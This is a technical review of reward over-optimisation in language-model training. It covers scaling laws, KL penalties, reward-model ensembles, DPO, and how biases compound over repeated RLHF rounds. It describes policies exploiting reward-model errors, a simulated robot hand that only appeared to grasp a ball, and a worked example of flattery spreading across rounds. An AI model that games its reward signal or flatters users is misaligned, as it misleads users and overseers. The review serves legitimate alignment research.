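Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of over-optimisation in language models. Because their experiments would have needed a huge number of human labels, they used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

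Two formulas fitted the results, with d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in gold score. The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The gold score rises more steeply when α is larger and starts to fall earlier when β is larger.

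With α = 1 and β = 0.3, the slope of the reinforcement learning (RL) formula, α − β − β log d, reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1 = 2.33. The gold score therefore peaks at d ≈ 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106, with a gain of βd ≈ 3.1. The gain falls to 2.0 at d = 20 and to about zero at d = 28. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models did better. In RL, α barely changed with the size of the reward model, while β fell smoothly. In the example, even a modest reduction in β, from 0.3 to 0.25, moves the peak to d ≈ 20 and raises the gain there to 5.0. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to extremal errors, and the gap between α and the slope of the proxy reward to selection on noise.

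RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so the two methods' values of d are not comparable. The methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy reward. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Like other simulations with a gold model, the experiment leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues name this gap as a second source of over-optimisation. Their example is a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Similarly, if labellers favour agreement with users' mistakes, a policy could become more sycophantic without its gold score falling.

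### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but they found no clean formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly beat chance. In one test, using four times as much data helped substantially, while training on the same data four times made no difference.

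Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a formula. They treat the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If developers collect M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the gain is at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the data limit is fairly simple. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy can't do better than pick the best of these, and the best of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) above the average. Allowing a KL divergence much larger than log(pM) therefore brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful limit by log 2, or only 0.69.

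The researchers tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while one based on M explained 57%. A formula based on log M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. So the experiment is good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The labels also came from the gold model, so the experiment has the same limitation as Gao and colleagues' experiment.

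### What a KL penalty can do

Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty in RL raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. This makes sense because the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so it limits real improvements as well as exploitation of the reward model's errors. They cautioned that the finding might be sensitive to their training settings.

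*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar trade-off. With a single reward model and 25% of labels flipped, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation but significantly lowered the gold score.

Other results are more favourable to the KL penalty. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares it with an objective that encourages varied responses and has no reference policy. A well-tuned KL penalty kept training stable, while the alternative over-optimised severely on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached similar KL divergences without immediate collapse, so a divergence that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. These results are compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding, because a penalty can keep a policy short of the peak without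 raising the peak.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak for training on a fixed set of comparisons. Suppose training raises the probability of one response from one in a million to one in ten and scales the others down by the same factor. The KL divergence is only about 1.1, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. The chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself and is about 10,000. Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty to DPO and prove that, under their assumptions, the resulting method is robust to over-optimisation.

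### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust high scores on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining the scores:

- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance between the models

Suppose a response deserves a score of 1, and five reward models give it 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The mean is 1.6, so the policy can still gain reward from the one faulty model's error. The lowest score is 1. The variance is 1.44, so with λ = 0.5 the third method gives 1.6 − 0.5 × 1.44 = 0.88.

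The researchers repeated Gao and colleagues' set-up with openly available models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five reward models. In their main best-of-n tests, with n up to 12,500, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance among its scores avoided over-optimisation. Using the mean score did not avoid it when 25% of the labels were wrong. All three methods achieved a higher final gold score than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO, the lowest-score and variance-penalty methods reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model had needed, and it had almost no effect on the gold score.

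The five models in each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. Their disagreements can therefore reveal errors caused by these random differences, but not errors that all five learn from the data. If labellers favour long answers, all five models might give a score of 2 to a long answer that deserves 1. The mean and the lowest score are then both 2 and the variance is zero, so no method of combining the scores removes the bias. Taking the lowest score protects the policy only if at least one model does not overestimate the response. Coste and colleagues tested only random label errors, so their results do not show that ensembles protect against systematic bias.

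Giving each member different comparisons helps only partly. Accidental patterns in one portion of the data may be missing from another, but a bias that most labellers share will appear in every portion.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a loose KL constraint, they peaked after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

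Part of the explanation is that the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses in each recorded pair. As the gap grows from 2 points to 5, the loss falls from 0.13 to 0.007, so training keeps widening gaps that already have the right sign. A gap can widen even while both responses become less likely, and the probability they lose goes to responses that nobody compared. IPO, a related method, aims for a fixed gap instead, and it over-optimised less. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) accordingly treats the problem in DPO as overfitting to the comparisons rather than exploiting a reward model.

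More recent experiments in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) show the same pattern. For every starting model tested, DPO's win rate against that model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not reliably find the best version, because the loss measures how well a model ranks existing responses, not how well it writes new ones.

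Their remedy is an ensemble of DPO policies, each trained on a separate portion of the comparisons. Roughly, the combined policy gives each response the lowest probability that any member assigns to it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Its win rate levelled off instead of falling, and at best reached 76% with a Llama model and 87% with Mistral, compared with 71% and 83% for the chi-squared method. Adding too many members made the Zephyr and Mistral policies worse, because each member learned from too little data.

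### Does an accurate reward model produce a good policy?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it ranks responses correctly in a test set. This works fairly well for best-of-n sampling. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scored 113 reward models on a new benchmark and used each to pick the best of 16 responses in other tests, including mathematics and coding. The correlation between benchmark score and average performance on those tests was 0.87.

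Accuracy was a much poorer guide to the results of PPO training, which Malik and colleagues tried with 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring reward models produced weaker policies, but those with benchmark scores between about 50 and 69 all produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because they started from a different model than the policy or were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

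Unlike best-of-n, RL depends on the distances between a reward model's scores as well as their order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that RL is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks every pair correctly. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum 10 times longer. The same reward model may give widely spaced scores to one policy's likely responses and nearly equal scores to another's, so the best reward model depends on the policy.

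In one experiment, a perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores raised the true reward more slowly than several models that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's own responses correctly. In longer runs, though, the true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect models and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate models also generally reached a given true reward with less KL divergence. The choice of responses used to test accuracy mattered too. One reward model ranked about 76% of pairs from an existing dataset correctly but only 59% of pairs from the policy itself, and it worked poorly for training.

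*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that some reward errors speed up learning. In RL, how fast a response's probability grows depends on both its advantage and how often the policy already produces it. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. In the paper's simplified model, the initial push towards the mediocre response is about 18 times as strong as the push towards the best one. The policy can then favour the mediocre response for a very long time before it finds the best one. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response a low score would prevent this.

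They also adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore errors that are unlikely to do harm, such as misranking responses that all score below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four policies, the adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did. Even so, the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

Shang and colleagues count errors on very rare responses as harmless, but their proof covers only a limited amount of training, and the longer the training, the rarer the responses have to be. An error that makes no difference in a short run can therefore dominate a long one. This is consistent with the example of the one-in-a-thousand fault, which hardly affects best-of-10 but ruins best-of-5,000.

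## How errors carry over from one round to the next

A round of RLHF leaves its mistakes in the policy. If the next round uses that policy as its reference, the KL penalty keeps the model close to those mistakes while a new reward model adds its own. A consistent bias then grows with every round, whereas random errors partly cancel. If every round returns to the original model instead, earlier mistakes disappear unless something else carries them forward, such as preference comparisons reused from earlier rounds.

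### Adding up the rewards

The exact solution for one round multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(s·r) and then rescales. Suppose each round's reference is the policy from the round before. Write π₀ for the original model and r_j for the reward model of round j. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so after k rounds

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(s\,(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_k)\big)$$

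Now split each reward model's score into the true reward r*, a bias b that is the same in every round, and a random error e_j that is independent from round to round. The exponent becomes

$$s\,k\,r^* + s\,k\,b + s\,(e_1 + \dots + e_k)$$

After k rounds, the true reward and the bias have both grown k-fold. The random errors partly cancel, so their sum typically grows only in proportion to √k. After nine rounds, for example, the true reward and the bias are nine times as large as after one round, while the random error is about three times as large. Random error therefore shrinks relative to the true reward, but the bias does not.

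If every round restarts from π₀, the exponent is s·r_k, which depends only on the latest reward. So neither the bias nor the benefit of earlier optimisation builds up across rounds.

This derivation assumes that training reaches the exact solution in every round and that every round has the same strength s. If the strengths differ, each reward is weighted in proportion to its round's s. The derivation also assumes that the random errors are independent and equally large, and that the bias stays the same as the policy changes. The last assumption is doubtful, because the policy's responses determine what labellers compare next.

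### A worked example

Suppose 10% of the original model's responses flatter the user, and every reward model overrates flattery by an amount that adds 0.5 to the exponent (s·b = 0.5). Flattering responses are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. Their odds start at 1/9, and each round multiplies the odds by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. The last column shows the typical random error in the exponent, assuming that the error from a single round is also 0.5.

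| Rounds | Bias in the exponent | Share of flattering responses | Typical random error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 15.5% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 23.2% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 33.2% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 57.5% | 1.12 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 94.3% | 1.58 |

With a restart from the original model each time, the bias would produce a share of 15.5% after every round.

One round at five times the strength would also multiply the odds by exp(2.5) and bring flattery to 57.5%. Comparing five rounds with one round at the same s therefore can't show that repetition itself amplifies a bias, because the five-round policy has had more optimisation. A fair comparison holds the total strength fixed, for example by comparing five rounds at s/5 with one round at s.

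In that comparison, the five-round exponent is s times the average of the five reward models' scores, so the result is the same as training once against the mean score of an ensemble. Flattery still ends up at 15.5%, but the typical random error falls from 0.5 to 0.22. Much of that reduction comes from having five times as many preference comparisons, and a single reward model trained on all of them would reduce random error by about as much.

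### When successive errors are related

Broader research on reinforcement learning supports the idea that errors can average out. In *Leverage the Average*, Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020) studied algorithms that repeatedly estimate the value of each action and update the policy under a KL penalty. They showed that the penalty implicitly averages the successive estimates, so their guarantee for the final policy depends on an average of the estimation errors, whereas earlier guarantees for such methods let errors accumulate. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions fail for neural networks, so they also tested the idea in extensive experiments.

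The errors cancel only under specific conditions. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) adds that a constant KL coefficient weights every round's error equally, even though errors are usually largest early in training. It proposes using a larger coefficient when errors are large. In RLHF, doubling the coefficient β in the first round would halve the first reward model's weight in the final policy.

It is also hard to keep errors independent. *StaQ* (2025) notes that developers often reuse the same network across iterations and train it on overlapping data, which makes successive errors similar. Its measurements in simple environments were fairly encouraging, since the average of recent errors became smaller than the latest error as training went on.

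The total error grows faster when the errors in different rounds are more alike. If the errors of any two rounds have correlation ρ, the sum over k rounds is typically √(k + k(k − 1)ρ) times as large as one round's error. Over five rounds, that factor is 2.2 when ρ = 0 and 3.9 when ρ = 0.5. It reaches 5 when ρ = 1, where the random error acts as a bias shared by every round.

Pooling comparisons across rounds creates this kind of correlation. Suppose each reward model gives equal weight to every batch of comparisons collected so far. With a moving reference, the first batch influences all five reward models, and its total weight is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28. The fifth batch influences only the last reward model, with a weight of 0.2, so a mistake in the first batch counts about eleven times as much as one in the fifth. Restarting from the original model removes this imbalance, because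 only the last reward model then matters and it weighs all five batches equally.

### Anchoring the reference

The reference can also be a mixture of the latest policy and a fixed model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse such a mixture over many rounds, with weight w on the latest policy and 1 − w on the fixed model. If the fixed model is also the starting model, the exponent after k rounds is

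$$s\,\big(r_k + w\,r_{k-1} + w^2\,r_{k-2} + \dots + w^{k-1}\,r_1\big)$$

Older rewards fade, so at w = 0.8 a reward model from ten rounds ago has 11% of its original weight. A bias that appears in every round builds up to at most 1/(1 − w) times its one-round size, which is twice at w = 0.5, five times at w = 0.8 and ten times at w = 0.9. In the flattery example, the share would level off at 23%, 57.5% and 94% for these three values of w. The same limit applies to the true reward, so anchoring limits the damage but doesn't improve the ratio of true reward to bias.

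Chen and colleagues work mainly with IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between responses. Its solution has the same exponential form, with a response's average win rate in place of its reward. They assume that people's preferences rank responses consistently, and that a response's lead over another is at least as large when the other ranks lower. They prove that with w = 1 the policy eventually puts all its probability on the top response. With w below 1 the policy never puts all its probability there, but it gets arbitrarily close as w approaches 1 or optimisation gets stronger.

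Small differences in reward compound over rounds even if the preferences contain no errors. If two answers start out equally common and one has a lead worth 0.1 in the exponent each round, the slightly better answer appears 99.3% of the time after 50 rounds with a moving reference. A small bias in the reward can have the same effect as a small difference in quality.

Chen and colleagues checked their theory on real ratings by building 4,924 consistently ordered sets of four responses from the HelpSteer dataset and computing 3,000 rounds for each. Variety fell sharply towards zero as w or the strength of optimisation rose. The experiment did not train language models, so it left out the errors a network makes when fitting the preferences.

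### A shared bias in trained models

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone, and then ran repeated rounds of DPO. In each round, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. The comparisons therefore favoured the trait every time, much like a bias that all labellers share. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly the trait showed in the answers to 12 test questions.

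The trait grew stronger across a wide range of settings, sometimes nearly to its maximum, when each round started from the previous round's model and used it as the reference. It mostly stayed level or faded when each round restarted from the original model. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second round.

These results fit the derivation well, but the two set-ups did not apply the same total amount of optimisation, which accumulated only in the continuing runs. We therefore can't tell how strong the trait would have become in one restarted round with a much weaker penalty. The preferences were also artificial, because the latest model's response won however extreme it was. A real labeller might stop preferring a trait once it became extreme.

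Growth of this kind can be hard to notice. Under continuing DPO, the AI judge usually found the text coherent, although sentences sometimes became much shorter. When Roe and colleagues instead trained models to imitate their predecessors' text, a trait rarely grew without the text degenerating, in one case into strings of emojis. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many DPO rounds build on one another.

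### Random flips over three rounds

Random label noise should be less dangerous. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested this with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, over three rounds of DPO. The first round used 12,000 recorded comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. After each round, the policy wrote new responses to the training prompts, and UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, ranked them. They then flipped a fixed share of the labels at random. Each round used the previous round's policy as its reference.

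The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano, a small AI judge, preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before DPO. The last two columns are for the researchers' own method, which merges past policies.

| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 2, merged | Round 3, merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
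| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 48.5% | 46.4% |

The bottom two rows are roughly what we would expect from the derivation. With half of the labels flipped, the comparisons carry no information, and the win rate hardly moves from 50%. With 70% flipped, most labels favour the worse response, so the noise acts as a consistent bias and the policy gets worse every round.

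The rows for 10% and 30% are more surprising because the win rate fell in the third round. Flips at these rates shrink the gaps between responses but don't reverse them, so that round should still have helped. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the win rate by 1.4 percentage points in the first round, 0.5 in the second and 4.2 in the third.

Chance could explain part of this. With 1,000 test prompts, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a fall from 61.5% to 59.7% is weak evidence on its own. But other measures also fell. On prompts from a different dataset, the win rate with 10% flips dropped from 57.4% to 51.1%. The average UltraRM score rose from 0.582 to 0.621 over two rounds, then fell to 0.589. UltraRM had also ranked the responses for the later rounds, so a mismatch between the labeller and the scorer can't explain that drop.

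Over-optimisation is one likely reason the noise didn't average out. When the reference model is updated each round, three rounds amount to roughly one round at three times the optimisation strength. Training on a noisier signal probably reaches peak quality sooner, so the third round could have pushed the noisy runs past their peak while the clean run was still improving.

The errors were probably not independent either. Every round used the same training prompts and continued with the same network, and an error in one round could change the responses that UltraRM ranked in the next. Flipped pairs also have an effect beyond shrinking the gaps, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks opposite to their labels, and more and more of those are flipped pairs as the policy improves during a round. Fu and Xue's results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

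The study shows that random flips can do more harm in later rounds than in the first. Because it covers only one small model, one training dataset and three rounds, it can't show how often this happens. It also reports no error ranges for these win rates. Even the row with no flips may be affected by labeling errors, because its first round used people's original labels, which contain mistakes.

### Merging past policies

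Fu and Xue blame the decline on errors that the reference policy inherits from the round before. Their remedy is to build the next reference from all the policies so far, by taking a weighted average of the networks' parameters:

$$\theta_{ref} = \sum_{t} c_t\, \theta_t, \qquad c_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_{t} c_t = 1$$

Here θ_t is the policy's parameters after round t, and θ_0 is the original model's parameters. The method keeps these parameters frozen and learns only the weights c_t, so that the merged model gives preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones. An extra term favors spreading the weight over several policies. Without it, nearly all the weight went to a single policy and the win rate with 10% flips was 63.0%. The win rate was 68.4% at the best setting, but when the term was too strong, the weights became almost equal and the win rate fell to 64.8%.

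Merging models makes rewards add up more slowly across rounds. Suppose that averaging parameters roughly averages the log-probabilities, which is plausible only for closely related models, and that every model has equal weight in the average. If the rewards are identical in every round, the exponent after three rounds is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 times that of one round, compared with three times for an ordinary moving reference. Merging would slow the growth of both a shared bias and the true signal.

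The learned weights helped nearly as much without added noise as with it. The gain in round 3 was 6.9 points with no labels flipped, 8.7 with 10% flipped and 5.7 with 30% flipped. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from a generally better reference policy, and less from special resistance to flipped labels. Stopping plain DPO after its best round would not have matched the learned weights. A stronger KL penalty might have closed some of the gap, but Fu and Xue kept β at 0.1 throughout.

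Merging stopped helping once half of the labels were wrong. The merged model then finished at 50.1%, no better than the model before DPO, and it finished at 46.4% when 70% of the labels were wrong. The method learns its merging weights from the same comparisons used to train the policies, so when most labels are wrong, it gives more weight to the policies that learned most from the errors.

### Where a fixed reference holds training back

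Going back to the original model has a drawback in DPO, which is explained in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), a paper on training models that handle both images and text. In later stages of training, the preferred response may be one that the original model almost never wrote. As soon as the policy makes that response somewhat more likely, the ratio between the two models' probabilities becomes huge. The DPO loss then produces almost no further update from that comparison.

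Suppose the original model gives a good response a probability of one in a million, the policy has raised it to one in a hundred, and the rejected response's probability has not changed. At β = 0.5, the loss now gives this pair's gradient only 1% of its maximum weight. If the developer makes the current policy the reference, the ratio of policy to reference probability returns to one and the weight returns to 50%. Training can then continue, although the response still appears only once in a hundred samples.

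When a comparison is mislabeled, a fixed reference policy limits how far repeated training on it can move the trained policy. If the reference is updated at the start of every round, each update lets the policy move further in the wrong direction.

### Resetting the reference under one reward model

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a case where moving the reference clearly helped. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that draws several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Every 200 training steps, they made the current policy the new reference. They kept the same reward model throughout, so this was one long round with a moving reference, and every stage shared the reward model's errors.

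If the reward doesn't change, k stages at KL coefficient β should in theory end at the same policy as one stage at β/k. Ackermann and colleagues derive this result, then show that training departs from it in practice. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger gold model supplying the labels. A run with resets at β = 0.3 and a run without resets at β = 0.06 reached similar proxy rewards at the point where the two should match in theory, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

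The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model scored above the reference summary in the dataset.

| Model | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference gave better results than any single value of β without resets. It also beat a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered the coefficient to β/i in stage i, although that schedule did better than a constant β. Resetting and the schedule have identical exact solutions at every stage, so resetting's advantage must come from the path that training takes.

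Ackermann and colleagues offer an explanation based on sharp peaks in the reward. Suppose the true rewards of two nearly identical responses can't differ by more than 0.2 points, but the reward model scores them more than 2 points apart. The model then gives the higher-scoring response at least an 88% chance of winning a comparison, when the true chance is at most 55%. Large score gaps between similar responses are therefore a sign of error, and a policy that settles on a sharp peak is probably exploiting such an error.

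In their runs, the gradient (which measures how steeply the average reward changes with the policy's weights) became large at the start of each stage. It shrank only after the reward had levelled off, and the reward model's predictions for the policy's current responses became more accurate as it did. Resetting at that point lets the policy continue from a region where the reward model is fairly reliable. Longer stages generally worked better but took more computation.

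The benefit was much less consistent on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions for which GPT-4.1-nano gave the preferences. Resets beat an ordinary KL penalty by half a point with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but trailed it by half a point at 1.5 billion and by 3.6 points at 3 billion. The researchers also repeated the whole process at 1.5 billion parameters to get three different reward models. Resets did better than the KL penalty with the most accurate reward model, by 42.4% to 38.5%, and worse with the other two.

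So a moving reference seems to help when the reward model is accurate and training has time to settle, but can do harm when the signal is poor or the policy has already gone wrong. This is consistent with simulations by Wolf and colleagues, where policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor failed to recover. But these studies used different training methods and different kinds of error, and none varied label quality and the choice of reference together in reinforcement learning.

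### Penalising the gradient directly

If resets work by leading the policy away from sharp peaks, a developer could aim for that directly. Ackermann and colleagues did so with gradient regularisation, which replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) - \gamma\, \big\| \nabla J(\pi) \big\|^2$$

J is the policy's average proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Finding the exact effect of this penalty would take a lot of compute, so the method computes the gradient, takes a tiny step along it and computes the gradient again. It uses the difference between the two to work out how to change the weights to make the gradient smaller.

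With gradient regularisation, the three models reached win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% against AlpacaFarm's reference answers, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with a KL penalty. The advantage was clearest with weak reward models. Gradient regularisation also helped on school mathematics problems when a small language model marked the answers. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without any penalty, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation.

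However, a bias towards length or agreement may not produce a sharp peak. If a reward model's scores rise gradually as answers become more flattering, similar answers get similar scores and the penalty has little effect. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument covers only errors that are too sharp, and that the method might steer a policy towards regions that are flat but wrong. Resets don't protect against such a bias either, because each new stage would add it to the exponent again, as in the flattery example.

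## What fresh comparisons repair, and what they leave

Fresh comparisons add information, whereas resetting the reference and penalising sharp peaks both work with the reward model a developer already has. Fresh comparisons give the next reward model examples of how people judge the kind of response it now has to score, which corrects many bad predictions. But they don't correct labellers' mistakes if the labellers repeat them.

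### Why the new responses matter

In the earlier example, a reward model wrongly gives a score of 10 to one response in a thousand. Among 1,000 pairs from the original policy, only about two would compare a faulty response with an ordinary one. Under best-of-1,000, 63% of the chosen responses are faulty, so about 465 of 1,000 new pairs would make that comparison. If labellers mostly pick the ordinary response, the next reward model will learn to score the fault lower. This works best if the developer stops optimising while both kinds of response are still common. Under best-of-5,000, nearly every chosen response is faulty, so only about 13 pairs in 1,000 would contain both kinds.

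Collecting more comparisons of the original policy's responses may not substitute for fresh ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that standard RLHF can miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons of this kind. The argument applies when the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly and so fits them best on the kinds of responses most common in its training data.

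Suppose the true reward of an answer L hundred words long is 4L − L², which peaks at 200 words, but the reward model can learn only a straight line. If it is trained on comparisons of answers around 100 words long, it learns that another 100 words adds about two points, so the policy writes longer and longer answers. Training it on comparisons of answers around 300 words long would teach it that another 100 words lowers the reward by about two points, and it would push the policy back toward shorter answers. Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, but with limited data they too learn mostly about common responses.

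### Anthropic's weekly updates

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the first detailed account of iterated RLHF for a language model assistant, with policies of up to 52 billion parameters. To check how far they could trust high scores, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimised a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores were similar for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training scored the policy higher than the other model did. Bai and colleagues suspected that their data contained too few very good responses for the reward models to learn from.

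They therefore put their best policy in front of crowdworkers, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and new policies. They repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks. By the end they had helpfulness comparisons from three sources:

- 44,000 "base" comparisons, from the model before RLHF
- 52,000 from best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16
- 22,000 "online" comparisons, from the successive RLHF policies

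The final reward model, trained on all three sources, predicted the crowdworkers' choices on 74% of the base test pairs, 70% of the best-of-n pairs and 67% of the online pairs. The same model produced all three figures, so the decline doesn't mean that retraining damaged it. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to good responses being harder to tell apart than mediocre ones. If so, the reward model may need more labels in later rounds to learn as much.

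Their best evidence for iterating comes from an experiment that kept the number of comparisons at about 44,000. The researchers trained one reward model on base comparisons alone and another on roughly equal shares of the three sources. They then trained a policy against each with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model. Dataset size can't explain that result, but the mixture included best-of-n comparisons, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds. The crowdworkers had probably also become better at the task over the project, which would make the later labels more accurate as well as more recent.

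Even the final reward model predicted much larger improvements than the crowdworkers' choices showed. A good part of the gap arose because the policy wrote only a single reply during training, to a conversation that other models had produced, while in the crowdworkers' tests the models being compared also wrote the earlier replies. New labels on single replies would not fully account for that difference.

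Bai and colleagues also worried that RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied and so limits what the next comparisons can cover. They partly dealt with this by deploying several versions of the policy at once. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that developers usually rely on the policy's own randomness to produce different responses, so the labels cover only what the policy happens to write.

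Repeated updating has since become normal practice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF as a process in which developers keep revising the preference data, evaluation prompts, safety policies and reward models.

### The predicted gain from several short rounds

Gao and colleagues used their formula for a single round of RL to estimate how much iteration could help. In that formula, moving a distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) gains d(α − β log d) in true reward. Now suppose the developer covers the same distance in k equal rounds and trains a fresh reward model for each. Every round covers d/k and gains

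$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right)$$

Adding up k of these gives

$$R_k(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

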